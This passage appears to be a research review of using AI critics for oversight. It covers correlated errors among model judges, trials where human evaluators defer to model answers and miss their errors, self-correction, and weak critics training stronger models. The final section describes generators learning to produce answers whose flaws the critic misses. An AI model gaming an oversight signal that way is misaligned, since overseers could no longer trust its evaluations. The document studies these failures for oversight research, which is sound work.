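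Even 40 readings by models from six families missed 32 of the 110 defective programs. Two model raters judged that in 25 of these cases, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do. More critics can't fix misses like these because they don't have the information they need, but a clearer specification might.

*PROBE* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents that search for bugs, where a second model mostly found bugs that the first had already found. The study ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared the model's findings with a reference set of bugs from human developers. Another model found 87% of the reference bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that every run had missed. Random searches with the same overall recall would have found between 12% and 17% of either group.

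### Do different models, prompts or tools make critics more independent?

Using models from different developers did little to reduce correlated errors in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

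Gorbett and colleagues explain why lower correlation may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Both models then accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% at the original ρ lowers it to 6.8%. In experiments that used probes to read the verdicts of 15 models, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share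 rose slightly.

Adding a different but weaker model can make a majority vote less accurate. Chen tested every group of three models from a pool of 15. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best model. But when the models were about equally good, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

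*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the overlap between critiques using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. When Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the material, reviewed it twice, both reviews found 52% of the errors that at least one found. For two reviews by different models, the overlap was between 37% and 46%. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

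The evidence on prompts is more limited. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answer options and made the judges' output more random, but the panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Kohli applied each change to all nine judges at once, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each judge had different instructions.

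Instructions can direct critics to flaws they would otherwise miss. When Dong told the auditor to look for behavior that the visible tests did not cover, its rejection rate rose by 31 percentage points for defective programs, but also by 21 points for correct ones. Song instead hid the original request from some reviewers. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for two Gemini models and hardly changed for GPT-5.4, but Song did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

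The clearest complement to a model auditor was a program that didn't use a model. In another of Dong's experiments, the program compared the numbers in scientific reports with their source files. It caught all 49 reports that contradicted their sources, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in both the report and its sources. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

Dong also planted faults in 140 datasets. A program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. If their errors were fully independent, we would expect them to flag 114 together, so their errors were close to independent, unlike those of models on a panel.

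## Do critiques make human evaluators more accurate?

A critique improves oversight only if the evaluator judges more accurately with it than without it. People can ignore a true critique or believe a false one, so the critic's precision and recall don't determine how accurate its reader will be. Researchers measure the effect in trials where some people judge work with a model's help and others judge it alone.

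### Planted flaws in summaries

In their 2022 trial with labelers, Saunders and colleagues used three summaries for each question: one written by the model, one written honestly by a labeler, and one in which the same labeler had hidden a deliberate flaw. Two people listed the flaws in each summary, one with the model's critiques and one without. They had no time limit and had never seen the text before.

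On the model's own summaries, reviewers reported a flaw in 78% of cases with critiques and 54% without. Critiques also lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These results alone don't show that critiques improved reviewers' judgment, because false critiques that persuaded people to object to good summaries would have shifted both numbers in the same direction.

Planted flaws remove this ambiguity. The labeler who wrote a misleading summary also described its intended flaw and later checked whether reviewers had found it. Because that flaw was known to be there, a reviewer who reported it was right, whatever prompted the report. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error.

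The labelers who had planted the flaws also judged everything else on the reviewers' lists. They accepted 71% of the entries from reviewers with critiques and 73% from reviewers without them, so precision hardly changed. But the reviewers with critiques wrote longer lists, with 0.96 valid flaws per summary instead of 0.62. Combined with the acceptance rates, these counts imply that the number of invalid flaws per summary also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39, so anyone using the longer lists would have had more invalid ones to deal with.

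The main weakness of this test is that every misleading summary had a flaw, so it can't show how often critiques lead people to reject a summary that is fine. Most of the additional flaws that reviewers reported across the whole trial were minor, although they found more major and critical ones too.

### Code reviews written with CriticGPT

In their 2024 trial, McAleese and colleagues pre-filled contractors' review forms with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often. Other contractors then rated the finished reviews.

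On programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews with CriticGPT than alone. These assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. Reviews by contractors working alone contained the fewest of both.

This is better evidence that the contractors checked the comments than the gain in comprehensiveness alone is. Deleting comments at random would probably have removed real bugs along with invented ones, so the contractors evidently recognized at least some of the false comments. CriticGPT alone did not match this combination of comprehensiveness and precision at any search setting.

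The trial measured the quality of the written reviews, but not whether reviewers reached the right verdict on each program or how they treated programs without bugs.

### A second look at answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT, without its search, criticize ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers came from tasks other than programming. When the critique named a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave an answer first rated flawless a rating that low only 6% of the time.

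The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT named a problem, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general, so we can't conclude that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to find a serious problem. If CriticGPT named a problem in 40% of all flawless-rated answers, its critiques would lead to a lower rating for 0.40 × 24%, or 9.6%, of them. If it named one in 25%, the figure would be 6%, the same as for a second rating without critiques.

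The answers that CriticGPT criticized were probably worse on average than the others, so an unaided contractor might have downgraded more than 6% of them. A fair comparison would give the same criticized answers to two groups of contractors and show the critiques to only one group. It would also need an independent check of whether the reported problems were real, because nobody had planted flaws in these answers and some contractors may have believed a false critique.

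### When deference looks like oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Both can lead to deference, in which an evaluator adopts the model's answer without really checking it.

A team of a person and a model can look better than it is when the person defers to the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 47.5%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest, the team scores 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%. This is higher than either scores alone, even though the person hasn't examined any of the model's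 arguments. On questions so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the team scores 70% and catches none of the model's errors.

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues suggest in *Confirmation bias* that this strategy helped produce a well-known early success. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people discuss difficult questions with a language model, and the pairs outperformed both the people alone and the model alone. Recchia's team reanalyzed 399 of these attempts, all on factual questions. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before incorrect ones, and accuracy was highest when they sent none.

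The pattern fits participants answering what they knew and otherwise trusting the model, but it doesn't prove they did this, because people may talk longer about harder questions anyway. The pattern also didn't appear in Bowman's other task, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. They couldn't have known those answers in advance, so their gain there needs another explanation.

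Recchia's team then ran its own small experiment, in which 192 people discussed two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, so neither group did better than the model alone.

*Confirmation bias* cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than either alone when the person was stronger.

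### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In the main study in *Confirmation bias*, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions in the same fields. They first estimated the probability of each of two answers, then revised their estimates after seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate to check its answer.

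The suggestions gave no overall advantage. Participants who received them chose the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with suggestions did slightly worse, but the remaining 39 showed no such difference. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups could have done at least as well on average by accepting those answers without any research.

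A research suggestion directs the reader to a topic but, unlike a critique, doesn't claim that anything in particular is wrong, so the reader still has to find the flaw. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. They thought that at least one suggestion for each question would point a non-expert in the right direction, but that on average only 39% of the suggestions would. The study therefore shows little about critiques that name the real error.

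The study is more informative about how people handle a plausible wrong answer. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

Failing to find an error is only weak evidence that an answer is right if the searcher would probably have missed the error anyway. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a non-expert's research exposes a wrong answer 20% of the time. A searcher who finds nothing should raise their confidence to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or 79%, and one who finds an error should lower it to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%, but in the experiment it rose. Although some participants may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and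 then corrected this, confirmation bias is the more natural explanation.

### Showing evidence or showing the verdict

If a model's answer biases people, one remedy is to show them what the model found but withhold its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking. Their model searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim in a sentence and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence.

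Over 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for the help that worked best on these difficult sentences. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 people, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the model's output. The table shows individual accuracy for the main conditions, with "higher" and "lower" marking statistically significant differences from working without help.

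| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (higher) | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (higher) | Lower |
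| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Reasoning with a verdict raised accuracy more when the model was right, but lowered it by about as much when the model was wrong. The result for evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but with nine forms of help in the comparison, one could appear to work by chance. However, a further 264 participants who saw the evidence reached 75.1%, but this follow-up had no new control group.

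Jain and colleagues then used the model's verdict where its confidence was high, and a majority vote of people who had evidence for the remaining sentences. This combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the model alone. People can therefore improve on a stronger model's accuracy if the system can identify when to consult them.

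In a later round, raters had more practice, and unaided individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the complete output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone.

A critique resembles both kinds of help. It implies a verdict by saying that something is wrong, but it can also quote the passage and give the reader a way to check. These results suggest that the quotation is the safer part, although none of the ten groups saw a critique.

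### Trials with models from 2026

Two trials from 2026 show that an overall gain in accuracy can mask people's deference to the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong.

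Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger trial with 416 people and 3,957 items, including transcripts that might contain deception and plans that might be unsafe. They tested two forms of help. In the first, people saw three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage people from deferring to the model. In the second, a Gemini model divided the task into subtasks and filled in the answers to which it assigned high confidence. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a vote among three people.

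| Form of help | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5 → 61.7 | +7.3 points | 36.7 → 20.6 |
| Subtasks | 62.5 → 64.5 | +11.5 points | 36.2 → 21.8 |

The overall figures hardly move because two large effects nearly cancel. If the model is right on a share *a* of items, and help adds *g* points on those items and costs *l* points on the others, overall accuracy changes by

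*ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*.

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so candidate answers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points overall (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8). With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same effects would raise accuracy by 5 points. If a trial reported only this gain, the help would look like a success, even though people would be catching far fewer of the model's errors.

Those errors are where an evaluator is most useful. Without help, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items. The figures in the table imply that this share fell to about 7% when people saw candidate answers. Unaided people's errors were also more independent of the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. Both forms of help reduced that independence.

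Hiding the model's ranking of the answers did not solve the problem. On a set of questions about lying, Shi and colleagues examined cases where the model's preferred answer was wrong but the correct one was also listed. Among responses that picked a listed answer, only 11% picked the correct one. People couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so the same features probably misled both them and the model.

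The effect varied a lot between tasks. Candidate answers and subtasks each raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is fair to treat groups differently. But people recognized 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so differences between the participants may explain part of the results. Both forms of help also proposed answers, whereas a critic looks for flaws in someone else's answer.

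### Hearing both sides

Debate resembles critique in that each debater attacks the other's claim. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, one copy argued for a single statement, which was false half of the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

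The gain is encouraging because the team measured participants' beliefs beforehand, so prior knowledge can't explain it. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The trial's 507 participants were also split across five experiments, and in one of these, the 8-point gain on a related question asked after the debate was not statistically significant.

The comparison group's adviser also differed from the usual arrangement in practice, open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it considers correct. Under open consultancy, Opus 4.5 might well have chosen the true statement most of the time, but Carro and colleagues did not test this. Recchia's team wrote in 2025 that it knew of no published trial in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

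Human evaluators who read debates can still be less accurate than model judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged 70.1% of COVID-19 claims correctly after reading debates about them. Language models that imitated people with similar backgrounds judged 78.5% correctly.

### What separates help from misplaced trust

Results were most favorable in trials where people could check a specific claim. Labelers could read the story, contractors could run the program, and fact-checkers could read the quoted source. People did worse when they had to judge law or surgery without training, or choose between complete answers that all sounded reasonable. The trials differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that ease of checking caused the better results.

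Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them a model's advice. This may help, but it is not enough by itself. The participants in *Confirmation bias* gave a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer and still became more confident in its mistakes. Most of them knew too little about the questions to have good reason to stick to their first opinion.

Giving several evaluators the same critique also risks making their opinions more alike. A small exercise described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) illustrates this risk. Four people rated a research paper on the basis of one AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are far too few to establish a pattern.

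A worked example shows why it is hard to tell whether evaluators check critiques or simply trust them. Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and the person and the critic have the error rates in the first two rows of the table. One evaluator accepts every critique. Another checks each critique, accepting 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Both rely on their own judgment when they have no critique they accept. For simplicity, assume that the person's errors are independent of the critic's and that every critique of a flawed answer is true.

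| Evaluator | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40% | 10% | 65% |
| Critic alone | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| Person who believes every critique | 76% | 37% | 70% |
| Person who checks critiques | 72% | 15% | 78% |

The person who believes every critique is more accurate than both the unaided person and the critic. In a trial that used only flawed answers, this person would seem to be the best evaluator. The difference between believing critiques and checking them shows up on sound answers, so a trial has to include sound answers and report the results on them separately.

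### Baselines for a fair trial

A trial should compare evaluators who see critiques with three baselines: unaided evaluators, the model alone, and evaluators who see the model's answer and reasons but no critique. Beating unaided evaluators is easy if the model is more accurate than they are, so the trial also needs the model's own accuracy, which evaluators could match by deferring to it. The third baseline is needed to separate the effect of the critique from the effect of learning the model's answer and reasons.

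Wen and colleagues used another version of the deference test in their experiments on critiques of critiques. They calculated how accurate participants would have been if they had followed the majority of the judgments they received. In school mathematics, people who compared two answers were 83% accurate, whereas following the majority would have made them 66% accurate, so they were clearly doing more than counting judgments.

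The groups must also put in similar effort. Shi and colleagues found that, on one dataset, old data had given their unaided group more than seven ratings per question, while the groups with help had about three. The extra ratings gave the unaided group an unfair advantage, which made help appear to reduce accuracy. On another dataset, their software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their formatting, but almost none from the group with subtasks. This error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset. The team corrected both problems before publishing.

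To show that critiques make evaluators more accurate, a trial has to measure whether people reach the right verdict. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), researchers randomly chose more than 20,000 reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and sent the reviewers AI feedback. About 27% of the reviewers revised their reviews, which grew by an average of 80 words. Reviewers who received feedback were also more likely to change their scores after the papers' authors replied. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that feedback changed what reviewers did, but nobody knows the correct score for a paper, so the trial can't show that their judgments became more accurate.

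## Do critiques improve the model being supervised?

A critique can go to the generator as well as to the evaluator. The generator can use it to revise its answer, which leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also train the generator on critiques, or on a critic's verdicts, so that it gives better answers before any revision.

### Revising with and without a critique

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help a model revise its own summaries. The model revised each summary either after reading a critique or from the summary alone. It then scored both versions for flaws and kept the revision only if the revision scored better. Both kinds of revision improved the summaries of large models but did little for small ones. Revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only when the model used the highest-rated of several critiques.

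This selection takes extra computation. With eight critiques, a revised summary requires ten calls to the model: one for the summary, eight for the critiques and one for the revision. When the model instead wrote eight new summaries and kept the best, it did about as well. Keeping the best of eight revisions written without critiques may have worked even better. The results were noisy, but Saunders and colleagues doubted that critiques would be competitive at equal compute.

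A fair test of critiques has to match compute, because sampling more answers raises accuracy even without critiques. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 70.1% of grade-school math problems with a single answer and 80.9% by taking the most common of 16 answers. A critique method that uses several calls per question therefore has to beat a vote that uses the same compute to show that the critiques help.

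Mirzaei made this comparison for three rounds of Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, out of 150 from each of the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school math) and MATH-500 (competition math).

| Model size and benchmark | One answer | Three rounds of critique and revision | Vote using as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
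| 1.5 billion: GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5 billion: MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion: GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3 billion: MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 billion: GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7 billion: MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Critiques and revisions did not bring a net gain over a single answer in any of the six settings. The vote did better in all six, and the difference was statistically significant in three. However, the models were small and had no special training as critics. A vote also needs short answers that a program can count, so it can't replace revision for essays or long programs.

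*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the opposite result, but critiques contributed little to its gain on MATH-500. Models wrote eight solutions to each problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, self-critique and correction, and then took a vote. This beat a plain vote among eight solutions in 18 of 20 tests, but it took 104 calls per problem instead of eight. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.4% to 58.0%. Rewriting and correction without the critiques still reached 55.6%, so the critiques contributed only 2.4 of the 28.6 points.

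Revision seems to be a better use of computation when the critic has something specific to check or has been trained. On tasks where an agent calls software tools, *RubricRefine* (2026) found that one round of revision guided by a checklist helped more than four extra attempts scored with the same checklist. More rounds added little, and they lowered the success rate on a set of arithmetic-heavy tasks. Xi and colleagues accounted for the extra model calls by comparing their trained critic with two and three times as much sampling, and still found revision more efficient. That comparison doesn't include the resources used to train the critic.

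### Self-correction without outside information

Some early reports of successful self-correction relied on an answer key, which a model wouldn't have in real use. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such experiments with and without the key. When revisions stopped as soon as an answer matched the key, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the key, GPT-4 had to judge whether to change its answer, and accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

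Revising answers in response to a critic's objections raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*f* > *pb*, which explains the difference. Here *p* is the share of answers that are right before revision, and *f* and *b* are again the chances of repairing a wrong answer and spoiling a right one. With the answer key, *b* is zero, so revision can only help. Without the key, a model that starts at 95.5% accuracy has to be more than 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one for revision to help, and GPT-4 couldn't judge its own reasoning that well.

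Huang and colleagues found that other gains came from poor initial instructions. In one writing task, the request for feedback spelled out requirements that the original request had left vague. When they added these requirements to the original request, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Training has since improved self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a trained model gained 4.4 points on competition mathematics by revising its own answers. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The rate at which revision made correct answers wrong changed more, falling from 15.8% to 1.4%.

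Newer models also correct themselves while they reason. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning, and every model tested could correct some of them before finishing its answer. All the models except R1, a reasoning model, still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

A separate round of self-correction helps less when a model already checks its work. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that self-correction brought only marginal gains for reasoning models. For a mix of models, Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The 18.6% baseline is below that, which suggests that many first answers failed for reasons other than faulty reasoning, such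 as an unusable format.

*Turing Agent* (2026) describes how loops of writing, critique and revision have become common in systems that work on research mathematics. One of these systems, Aletheia, combines a generator, a verifier and a reviser. It solved six of the ten research problems in First Proof, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Such results are evidence for the whole loop rather than for critique alone, since nobody compared the loop with the same amount of plain sampling.

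Even a good critique may not lead to a good revision. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received high-quality feedback over several rounds, but their accuracy leveled off below what full use of the feedback would have allowed. Different sampling strategies reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it, and the cause is still unclear.

### A weak critic for a stronger generator

For oversight, the most important case is a critic that is weaker than the generator. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, tests this case directly. It argues that a weak critic can help by pointing out a missing condition or a special case that needs checking, and that it doesn't have to solve the problem or judge the answer because the stronger model can do the rest.

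In the first experiment, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) answered a question, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) critiqued the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. The team repeated this up to 16 times per question and reported pass@*k*, which counts a question as solved if any of *k* final answers is right. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

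To study critique quality, the team also chose one critique per question and had Phi-4 use it to revise all *k* answers. Where possible, the "best" critique came from an attempt in which revision had corrected a wrong answer, and the "worst" from one in which revision had made a right answer wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Critiques | GPQA Diamond: pass@1 | GPQA Diamond: pass@16 | IFEval: pass@1 | IFEval: pass@16 |
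|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 50.5 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 77.8 |
| Ordinary, one per answer | 52.0 | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 |
| Best, shared by all answers | 51.5 | 92.4 | 73.8 | 90.9 |
| Random, shared by all answers | 52.0 | 87.4 | 71.3 | 88.5 |
| Worst, shared by all answers | 51.5 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |

The gain of 6.6 points in pass@16 on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence of better reasoning. Guessing at random among four options would produce the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁶). Anything that makes the model's answers vary more between attempts can therefore raise pass@16, even if each attempt is no more likely to be right. The gain in pass@1 was only 1.5 points, or about three of the 198 questions.

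Each revision also requires a second call to the strong model. The published figures allow a comparison of *k* revised answers with 2*k* unrevised ones, which take the same number of calls.

| Calls to Phi-4 | GPQA Diamond: no critique | GPQA Diamond: ordinary critiques | IFEval: no critique | IFEval: ordinary critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| 4 | 74.8 | 66.7 | 72.3 | 79.7 |
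| 8 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 75.5 | 84.6 |
| 16 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 77.8 | 88.1 |

This comparison favors plain sampling, because plain sampling gets twice as many final answers under pass@*k*. Revision with critiques still does better on IFEval, but on GPQA Diamond it trails plain sampling until 16 calls. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 competition mathematics problems, and plain sampling matched or beat critiques at every number of calls.

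The IFEval gain may come more from revision than from the critiques. The experiment did not test Phi-4 revising without a critique, and rereading the instructions might be enough for it to notice one it had missed. Even with the "worst" critiques, pass@16 was 10 points higher than without revision. But these critiques were not as bad as the label suggests, because many questions probably had no critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

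The differences between the best and worst critiques should also be interpreted cautiously. Selecting them required the correct answers, so an evaluator without an answer key couldn't do it. With a single attempt, there is only one critique to select, so the best, random and worst conditions should score the same at pass@1, apart from chance. On IFEval, their pass@1 scores range from 68.3% to 73.8%, which suggests that chance alone can produce differences of several points.

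### Training on the weak critic's advice

The second half of the study trains the strong model so that it no longer needs the critic:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticizes each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for being relevant and useful.
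3. The strong model goes through its original answer again with the critique in view and assigns probabilities to every possible next token. Training moves the same model, without the critique, toward those probabilities.

If *x* is the question, *y* the original answer and *f* the critique, the last step minimizes the sum over all positions *t* of

KL( π(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>) ),

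where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the answer up to that point, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a critique objects that an answer uses commas although the instructions forbid them. With this critique in view, the model finds another comma less likely, and training makes it less likely without the critique too. The team repeats the whole process with new answers, because the trained model makes different mistakes.

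On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed there until the end of training. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, the average for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training but fell to 39.3% after ten. The paper's headline result uses the 42.7% peak, which the team identified using the same 121 questions it used to measure the gain. The GPQA result is therefore much weaker than the IFEval result.

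The filter also limits what we can conclude about oversight from the study. The paper is about tasks that nobody can label reliably, but using the filter requires knowing whether each revised answer is correct. Developers who know that could train the model directly on correct answers, and the main experiments don't include a model trained on the same information without critiques.

### Inaccurate, incomplete and unconstructive critiques

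*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses video captions to test, under more controlled conditions, which properties of a critique matter in training. In a reversal of the usual roles, a model drafted a detailed description of a video, a trained expert critiqued it, and the model revised it until the expert found it accurate. The team collected about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and final caption, kept 5,000 for testing, and trained Qwen3-VL, an open model that processes video, on the rest.

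They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the experts' critiques in one way at a time. For the critique "the man is wearing black, not white", the inaccurate version says that he is wearing blue, and the unconstructive version says only that he is not wearing white. Incomplete versions leave out a necessary correction. The team trained a model on each version and tested it on writing captions, telling the final caption from the draft, and writing critiques. The scores for captions and critiques measure how many short word sequences match the experts' versions.

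| Critiques used in training | Captions | Final caption recognized | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert critiques after a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Expert critiques before that check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
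| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

Each kind of damage to the critiques removed most of their benefit. A model trained only on final captions, without critiques or labels showing which caption was better, scored 12.0 on writing captions, about the same as the model trained on inaccurate critiques. Training on critiques by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the video, worked little better, so Gemini was evidently not good enough to replace the experts on this task.

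The order of the three kinds of damage doesn't show which property matters most, because replacing a fact and deleting a correction may do different amounts of harm. Scoring critiques by matching word sequences also rewards a model for writing like the experts, and a model trained on altered critiques will almost inevitably score low. Accuracy at recognizing the final caption doesn't depend on wording in this way, and it fell to about chance with inaccurate critiques.

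### Generators that learn what the critic misses

A few rounds of revision test a critic only lightly. In training, the critic scores many thousands of the generator's answers, and the generator changes to score better. An answer whose flaw the critic misses scores as well as a flawless one. If such answers are also easier to write than flawless ones, training will make them more common, and the critic's recall will fall even though the critic hasn't changed.

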